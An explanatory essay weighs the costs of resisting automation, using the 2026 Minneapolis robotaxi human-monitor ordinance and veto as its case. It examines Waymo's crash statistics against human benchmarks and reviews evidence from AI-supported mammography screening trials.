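# The Costs of Resisting Beneficial Automation: Lives, Welfare and Status-Quo Bias

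## What is being resisted, and what a refusal can cost

Resistance to automation is any act that stops or slows the replacement of people by machines. English textile workers smashed knitting frames and power looms in the 1810s, and unions have bargained over new machinery ever since. Artificial intelligence has widened the argument because machines now do work in which a mistake can injure someone, such as driving a taxi or reading a medical scan. Where the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person, keeping the person leads to more injuries and missed diagnoses, and it also costs the public money. Some researchers who study the risks of AI respond that keeping people in these roles may also protect their influence over society, which comes partly from society's need for their work. Anyone judging a refusal to automate has to weigh the harm it causes against the influence it may protect.

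A dispute in Minneapolis in the autumn of 2026 raised most of the difficulties. In September, four of the thirteen City Council members proposed an ordinance on robotaxis, taxis that software drives with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had begun testing in Minneapolis and neighbouring St. Paul in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a person in the front seat. It had not yet carried a paying passenger there. The ordinance would have required companies to keep a licensed driver, the "human monitor", in the front seat of every car after testing ended. The monitor would have needed "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The company would have had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage and obtain a licence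 from the city. The rules would have started in October 2027 and covered every operator, including Waymo, Tesla's Cybercabs and Amazon's Zoox (KYMA, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules*).

Supporters gave two main reasons, safety and jobs. Robin Wonsley, a council member who helped write the ordinance, pointed to Waymo cars in other cities that had got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Uber and Lyft drivers told the public hearing on 22 September that they feared for their income. Another council member, Jamal Osman, argued in MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while fares paid to Waymo go "back to Silicon Valley". Jobs seem to have mattered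 more. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, describes the wish to protect them as bigger than the concern for safety, and the policy's name, "Workers Drive Minneapolis", also suggests this.

The council passed the ordinance on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey explained the next day why he was vetoing it, as Longworth reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). One of his objections was that requiring a driver in a driverless car doesn't make sense. Before the vote, his spokesperson had called the measure "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to pre-empt the city, meaning to take away its power to make rules on the subject, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). A bill in the Minnesota House contained a section that would have done this for autonomous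 vehicles, and the City of Minneapolis (2026) had written to the House transportation committee in March to oppose that section. Frey wanted the state to lead on regulation, but he evidently thought that a provocative ordinance could lead the state to take away what say the city had.

The council needed nine votes to override the veto but got seven on 15 October, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Wonsley said the supporters would try again. That same week, St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest rules for the city.

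### Substitution, assistance and resistance

Automation can substitute for a person by doing a task in their place, or assist a person who still does the task. Phoenix Stremski, who spoke at the Minneapolis hearing, described a case of assistance. She uses the autonomous features of her Tesla most of the time but takes over in tricky conditions, because in road construction season the car has headed for a 15-foot-deep ditch. She is still the driver, whereas a Waymo taxi with an empty front seat replaces the driver, so the record of either car is a poor guide to the other.

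The Minneapolis monitor fits neither description neatly, since the software would have done the driving while the monitor watched. The requirement is a human-presence rule, meaning that a person must be present or sign off even though the machine could do the task alone. Such rules differ considerably in what the person must do. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature requires only that a "human safety operator" be a properly licensed person seated in the driver's seat. A bill from Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, is stricter. It would require taxis and other cars for hire to have a human driver "engaged in the task of driving", as John Stossel quotes it in *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026), a column in the libertarian magazine Reason. That would forbid replacing the driver with software in those cars.

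Resistance also takes quieter forms. A legislature can cap the number of machines in service, and a union can write limits on automation into its labour contract. Delay is easy to overlook because nobody has to vote against anything. Minnesota chapters of the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, two large American labour organisations, called for a study of safety and of the effects on workers before the state authorised driverless cars, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). State legislators drafted rules that spring but passed none. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to let the cars expand beyond New York City. Asking for a study may be wise, but it is still resistance, because the word describes an effect, not a judgement. A hospital that takes years to buy a proven system resists in the same sense, whatever its intentions.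 So does a passenger who refuses to ride in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center poll that Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in one.

### What would have happened otherwise

The loss from a refusal is only the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). In Minneapolis, the counterfactual was far from clear.

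Minnesota has no specific rules for autonomous vehicles, and most of its driving laws are written for a driver who can answer for a crash or a traffic stop. Some council members concluded that the vehicles are therefore allowed. Scott Dibble, a state senator who is drafting statewide legislation, told MPR News that the lack of rules means they can't operate. If Dibble is right, no driverless taxi could have carried passengers until the legislature acted, and the ordinance would have caused no loss before then. If the council members are right, the loss would have begun in October 2027 at the earliest, when the rules took effect, and later if Waymo was slow to launch.

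The companies' response was just as uncertain. If Waymo had accepted the rule and paid its monitors, the software would still have done the driving, so passengers would have kept whatever safety it offers, and the main loss would have been the monitor's wage. If Waymo had stayed out of Minneapolis, the city would have lost the rides and any safety gain. By calling the rule a "back door ban" and a "de facto ban", Frey and Waymo respectively implied that the company would have stayed out. That prediction is plausible, since a business built on doing without drivers has little reason to run a service that must pay for one. But Waymo had an interest in making it, and in another statement the company claimed only that the ordinance would limit its ability to operate. Much of the argument about lives in Minneapolis depends on this uncertain prediction.

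It also matters what a driverless ride replaces, which might be a ride with an Uber driver, a trip in the passenger's own car, or no trip. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, told the hearing that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly, and that poor transport is part of the reason disabled people miss out on jobs. For a passenger like him, the alternative to a driverless taxi may be staying at home.

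Osman said in the Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* that Waymo would "put thousands of people out of work". Rogelberg reports that autonomous vehicles had less than 1% of the American rideshare market in 2025 and that Goldman Sachs projected about 8% by 2030. On that forecast, most drivers would have kept their work for some years with or without a monitor rule. But the forecast may be low, since Stossel reports that weekly robotaxi trips rose from 50,000 to 500,000 in two years. A national average can also hide a fast change in one city.

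### The two sides of the account

Refusing automation can lead to crashes that a safer automated driver would have avoided, or missed cancers that a more accurate scan-reading system would have caught. Customers also pay more for a service that still employs a person to do what a machine could.

Stossel argues that politicians who slow robotaxis down have "blood on their hands", because car accidents kill about 100 Americans a day and robotaxis generate far fewer injury claims than human drivers. The argument holds if robotaxis are in fact safer, which depends on the crash record and on what they are compared with, and if the refusal keeps them off the road. But the figure of 100 a day is a poor measure of the harm done by any single rule, because it counts every road death in the country and a taxi ordinance doesn't affect most driving. The harm from the Minneapolis ordinance would have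 been the much smaller number of deaths and injuries that driverless taxis would have prevented in one city while the rule kept them out. Nobody could have identified the victims, which makes this kind of loss easy to ignore.

The other side of the trade-off is structural safety value, the protection a society gets from needing people in its economy and institutions, apart from how well they do each task. A city that depends on thousands of drivers has to listen when they refuse to drive. If one company's software drives everyone instead, the drivers lose that leverage, even if every ride is safer.

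The argument here is that small losses of influence add up. People have influence over employers and governments partly because those institutions need their work. Each substitution of a machine for human work reduces that need slightly. Each also makes sense by itself, since the gain is plain and the lost influence is too small to notice. A long run of sensible decisions could therefore leave people with very little say, although nobody chose that result and no machine seized power. Writers on AI call this gradual disempowerment. Wonsley made a related point after the override vote, when she told MPR News that she wanted rules that "put workers and local government in the driver's seat".

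An obvious reply is that this argument would also have justified resisting every earlier machine. Typists, switchboard operators and elevator operators lost their jobs, as Stossel points out, and most of them found others. People who worry about disempowerment have to argue that AI is different because it may leave displaced workers few other kinds of work. That could be true, but we can't determine it from what happens to taxi drivers.

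Deaths and fares are measured in numbers, but so far influence is not. Someone weighing them against each other can therefore carelessly count influence as nothing, or deliberately give it whatever weight their preferred conclusion requires.

### Three motives in one rule

A rule like the Minneapolis one can serve task safety, income or control, and its defenders often switch between these aims. In his interview with Stossel, Sepulveda first defended his bill by saying that robotaxis would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. Stossel, who is openly hostile to the bill, asked whether he would keep the driver even if the driver were worse than the machine. Sepulveda answered that he didn't think a person would be worse. That is a claim about crashes, which needs different evidence from a claim about jobs.

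Task safety is the claim that the work goes better with a person there. Supporting it requires error or crash rates compared with the human benchmark, the rate for people doing the same task in the same conditions. A rule requiring a human monitor also needs evidence that a person who almost never has to act will act in time. The clause about access to steering and brakes fits this motive. A crash rate at which the rule lapsed would also fit, because a safety rule is no longer needed once the machine has been shown to be safe. Wonsley did say that the 2027 start date left time for changes as the council learned more. The council passed the ordinance on October 1, and it expected a staff report that month on some of the open questions about safety and job losses.

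Assessing the income motive requires knowing how many drivers would lose work and how soon, what they would earn instead, and whether the same people would get the monitor jobs, which pay minimum wage. None of this depends on how well the car drives. Requiring a monitor can also be compared with other remedies. When Sepulveda said of Waymo "let them pay for the disruption to the labor force", he was in effect describing compensation, which could help drivers without putting one in each car.

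Control is about who decides. Wonsley (2025), in *Ward 2 Updates*, a newsletter to constituents, complained that Waymo had told the mayor's administration about its test rides a week before the council heard of them. She compared the moment with the arrival of Uber and Lyft a decade earlier, after which the city spent years catching up. The worry about "invasive surveillance" by systems that run whole fleets, which Axios quotes from the debate at the state Capitol, is also about control. The relevant evidence is what the city and its drivers can make a company do now, and whether they could still do it once the drivers had gone. Structural safety value is the same motive at the scale of a whole society. Requiring a monitor in the car may be a weak way to keep control. The ordinance also required a city licence, which might give the council more control over Waymo than monitors would if the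 council could refuse or withdraw it.

### The order of the questions

The order matters because structural safety value is the easiest of these things to assert and the hardest to measure. Somebody who begins with it can justify any refusal. Somebody who stops after counting crashes will approve every substitution, however many have gone before. A judge of such a proposal does better to ask:

1. Is the machine better than the people who do the task now, in the same conditions? If it is neither better nor cheaper, refusing it costs little and the inquiry can stop.
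2. What would the refusal cost against the counterfactual, both in harm from delay and in dearer services?
3. Would its defenders want the human role if it weren't already there? A preference that rests only on the present state of affairs is status-quo bias.
4. What does the human role protect, apart from the quality of the work?
5. Is that protection worth the cost?
6. Could something else provide the protection while the machine does the task? In Minneapolis the candidates would have included a city licence without the monitor, and payments to drivers who lost their work.

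## Checking whether driverless cars are safer

Minneapolis had no crash record of its own because Waymo was still testing there, so the evidence comes from cities where its cars run without a human driver. Waymo's Safety Impact web page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. The company describes this as 95% fewer.

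### From rates to crashes

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. (Waymo rounds the published rate to 0.21, so multiplying it by 271.3 gives 57.) The same arithmetic gives the counts below for the other outcomes. The counts include crashes that hurt people inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

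| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is the most striking figure and the least certain, because it depends on three crashes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run averages that fit the observed count, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. Even 8.8 is 85% below 58, so luck can't explain the gap, but one or two more bad crashes would change the reduction by several points. The injury figure is much steadier because it rests on 183 crashes. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles and the same reduction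 at 220 million (Waymo 2026).

The gain varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where the benchmark rate would give 404. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was much smaller, from 169 to 88, though a driver, human or not, can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light.

### Matching two kinds of record

The Waymo figures come from crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Waymo counts any report that alleges an injury as an injury crash. It counts a crash as serious only if the police report, which it requests, records an incapacitating injury or a death. If the police report hasn't arrived in time, Waymo marks the case as unknown,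 so the count of three serious crashes could rise without any new crash.

Human drivers don't file such reports, so their crash rate is calculated from police-recorded crashes in state databases, divided by official estimates of miles driven. For this comparison, Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates and excludes freeways.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and correcting for this raises the human benchmark by nearly half. The correction is easy to dispute, because the estimate is national and Waymo admits that underreporting may differ from place to place. But without it the benchmark would still be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% below that. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so any that went unreported make human drivers look safer than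 they are.

Weighting by location matters more. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, and a taxi service spends much of its time there. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles that it drives there. This gives San Francisco a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times Phoenix's. San Francisco also accounts for over half of the 58 serious crashes that the benchmark predicts, so it is the first place to check for problems with the weighting.

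Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with "one crash per 200 miles". Waymo avoids this error by counting vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. The United States as a whole has 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

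Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's crash rate was significantly higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but a peer-reviewed journal published it, and Waymo posts the mileage and a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

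### What outside researchers found

Waymo measures its own mileage, files its own crash reports and publishes the comparison with human drivers, and critics quoted by Quartz want more evaluation by people with no stake in the result. The most thorough attempt came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account in each federal crash report from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They did this instead of correcting for unreported human crashes. Many of the reports described minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

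The sample held 736 crashes from all operators on public roads with the automation engaged. The analysis included 159 of them, counting the doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. This is a reduction of 68%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, almost the same as the figure Waymo reports using a different method.

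The two analyses differ in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's crash rate there is 35% below that of human drivers and its injury rate about 76% below, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Their human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap, and geography probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city at the time, but Teoh and colleagues compared them with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. This probably understates Waymo's advantage, since the city's streets are harder to drive than the suburbs'. Waymo's figure, however, depends on its weighting being right. The true reduction may well lie between the two estimates.

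Small samples can also mislead. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) took its headline from the one city where the study found Waymo slightly worse than people. That result came from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

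Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that worked with Waymo on the study, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, which were 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury for Waymo. Because these were claims by other people, they are a better guide to blame than a crash count. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurers, said after the IIHS study that companies still need credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses before they price automated miles differently.

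Injury figures are hard to compare because some driverless cars are empty and have no occupant to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure the effect across all operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes in the comparison, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of the driverless ones that had a passenger. On those numbers, empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but they can't account for the difference in how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is a good answer, though empty cars probably still explain some of the fall in injury crashes.

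None of these studies is wholly independent of Waymo. The IIHS researchers had to use the company's own mileage data. The operators also write the crash narratives, and Jang found that their wording matters. Federal data on the point of contact showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the narratives identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven of them.

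### Drivers, roads and weather

The benchmark includes all drivers, even those who are drunk, looking at their phones, or in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo argues that this is the right test of what its cars add to the status quo, and it is if a robotaxi ride replaces an average trip. But in Minneapolis many rides would have replaced trips with Uber or Lyft drivers, who are at work and presumably sober. Waymo says that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to compare its cars with taxi drivers or sober drivers.

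Waymo's safety advantage shrinks only slightly when it is compared with newer cars. When Swiss Re limited the comparison to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions fell from 88% to 86% and from 92% to 90%. Comparing Waymo only with sober drivers could make more difference, but to match its injury rate, they would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average driver's rate. That seems unlikely, but it is a guess. Whether a machine should have to beat the average driver or the best one depends partly on why people hold machines to a higher standard than each other.

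The choice of roads also affects the comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not drive during the study period. Waymo has since begun to drive on freeways, but it still leaves them out of its figures because it has too few miles there. In June 2026, Carscoops reported on a recall of Waymo cars that failed to recognise closed freeways.

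For Minneapolis, the larger gap in Waymo's record is snow, because none of the five areas it covers gets much. Even if every figure above is accurate, Waymo hasn't shown that its cars are safer than local drivers in a Minnesota January. That is a stronger reason to demand winter testing than to require a monitor in July.

Deaths are too rare to establish a firm death rate for Waymo's cars, and the company doesn't publish one. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or roughly six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about one time in seven by chance. Claims about lives that robotaxis would save therefore depend on the fall in serious injuries and the reasonable assumption that deaths fall too.

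People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal collision in the country to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

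The serious-injury count will probably rise as well. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles, in which a car hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved and struck a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a crash in Atlanta that October. A speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of who caused them, and the human benchmark includes them too.

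### Failures that a crash rate misses

A car can drive dangerously for months without hitting anyone, and injury rates don't count its near misses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus. The Robot Report describes how the Austin school district listed 19 such passes in its city that school year and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct the software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

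The episode also shows that a fault in shared software can repeat the same mistake in every car that runs it, whereas a careless driver endangers the people near one car. A repair can likewise reach the whole fleet in one update.

Even a recorded crash doesn't always show whether a human driver would have done better. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Many human drivers would have hit the child harder, but a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and, where almost any human driver would have moved,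 stayed there until rescuers lifted the car, according to a federal report quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Wonsley cited interference at emergency scenes as one reason for the Minneapolis ordinance, and the complaint has substance. Officials have cited robotaxis that drove through crime scenes or got in the way of fire crews and paramedics, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). When a robotaxi delays an ambulance, crash statistics don't count the harm to the patient. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a 24-hour hotline for emergency crews and let officials close an area to the cars digitally. Waymo supports the bill. An earlier Mullin bill would make companies report sudden stops and blocked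 responders, which would provide a count of these incidents.

NHTSA also investigated Waymo cars that hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and Fox News reports that it closed the case in July 2025. The known failures look small next to about 840 fewer injury crashes. But nobody counts blocked ambulances and illegal passes as carefully as crashes, so the comparison makes the cars look somewhat better than they are.

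### From Waymo to other operators

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence of how safe Tesla's or Zoox's cars are, because the companies use different software and sensors and decide differently when to remove the human driver.

Evidence that one company's driverless cars are safer than human drivers may not apply to another's, even in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate per million miles was below the benchmark for human drivers, while the rate for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was far above it. The comparison was limited, covering only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person along the road.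 Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and NHTSA later found that it had failed to report the crash fully.

No such comparison is possible for the companies now entering the market, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and operators must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far its cars drove. Tesla was also testing driverless cars, but the study did not cover them (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

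Because mileage data are missing, Jang's analysis compares the types of crash rather than how often they happen. Across all operators, driverless cars had a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers did, and they rarely ran into the back of another car. The rear-end result held when Jang excluded Waymo, though few crashes remained. But the mix would be the same for a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in every way. The federal data also record drivers inconsistently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with no driver listed, all but one were Waymo's, so a researcher who uses that entry to select driverless crashes will study almost only Waymo's.

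Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising. A city could require the same data as a condition of a licence. Until someone does, councils have no crash rate for judging whether a Tesla or Zoox robotaxi is safer than a human driver.

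## Checking whether AI diagnosis is better

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, so that only chance and the AI separate the two groups. Robotaxi researchers have to build a human benchmark from police reports. In the strongest medical trial of this kind, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

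### The Swedish screening trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group, software first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

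The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Some grow quickly after the scan, and others were already present when radiologists cleared the scan. The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the sensitivity figures.

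| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It was designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance, in this case 20%, rather than whether it was better, as in an ordinary trial. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, here the saved reading time. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below 1.20, so the AI passed, but narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past the margin.

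Standard reading would leave about 1,760 interval cancers in a million women. The trial's result is consistent with anything from about 620 fewer with AI to about 320 more, with about 210 fewer as the best single estimate. The trial therefore shows that AI support is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) states in its opening summary that AI "reduced the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%". In fact, the AI group had more breast cancer diagnoses, and the 12% is an uncertain estimate of the reduction in interval cancers.

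The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and numbers this small are suggestive at best. The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, since a gap that large would arise only about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally sensitive.

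### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, and chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap of 65. Screening with AI must have found some cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected during the trial.

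Finding more cancers can be good or bad. A cancer that would have appeared at the next screening, larger and harder to treat, is worth finding early. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is overdiagnosis, and the woman may have surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, in which further tests show that there was no cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that about 10% to more than 50% of the cancer found by breast screening is overdiagnosed.

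Overdiagnosis also inflates a screening method's measured sensitivity, because every harmless cancer it finds counts as a success. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 65 extra cancers were harmless. Excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 77% (273 of 355), against 74% for two radiologists, and remove most of the gain.

Some evidence counts against this gloomy reading. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small and confined to the breast. If the AI found cancers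 early, women in that group should have fewer of them at the next screening. That would be more informative, but MASAI covered only one round.

### A radiologist read every scan

In the trial, software replaced the second reader for most scans and assisted the remaining reader. The design can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans and how much from the marks on the image. The trial also didn't show how the software would do by itself, because a radiologist looked at every woman's scan before she received a result. In a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI". The findings may also differ elsewhere, because only 16 radiologists took part, all but two of them with more than five years' experience, and all the sites were in south-west Sweden.

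*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a much larger study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany under ordinary working conditions. The software tagged scans it rated as clearly normal and alerted radiologists if they passed as normal a scan it rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6%, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way.

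But the 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%. The other half of the gain comes from a statistical correction that gives most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read either way. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and on a comparison where there should have been no effect, and found almost no bias. But the second test had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so some bias is possible. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

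Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in the German results than in the Swedish ones. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and often never do. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The AI's alerts are the best evidence that it helps find cancers. Radiologists changed their minds about the scans of 1,077 women after an alert, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, which was invasive in 142.

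The European position paper also cites a programme, apparently Denmark's, that detected 17% more cancers after adopting AI, with 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives. Like PRAIM, it had no random assignment. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled the evidence in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and found a detection gain of 22% in studies without random assignment and 13% in randomised and paired trials. The interval for the 13% gain ran from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. Programmes that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so the smaller figure deserves more trust even though it is less precise.

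### When no radiologist looks

The closest thing to a trial of AI working alone took place in Spain. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose scans were read in two ways in parallel. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. In the second, software declared the low-risk scans normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The second method required 63.6% less radiologist work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual method.

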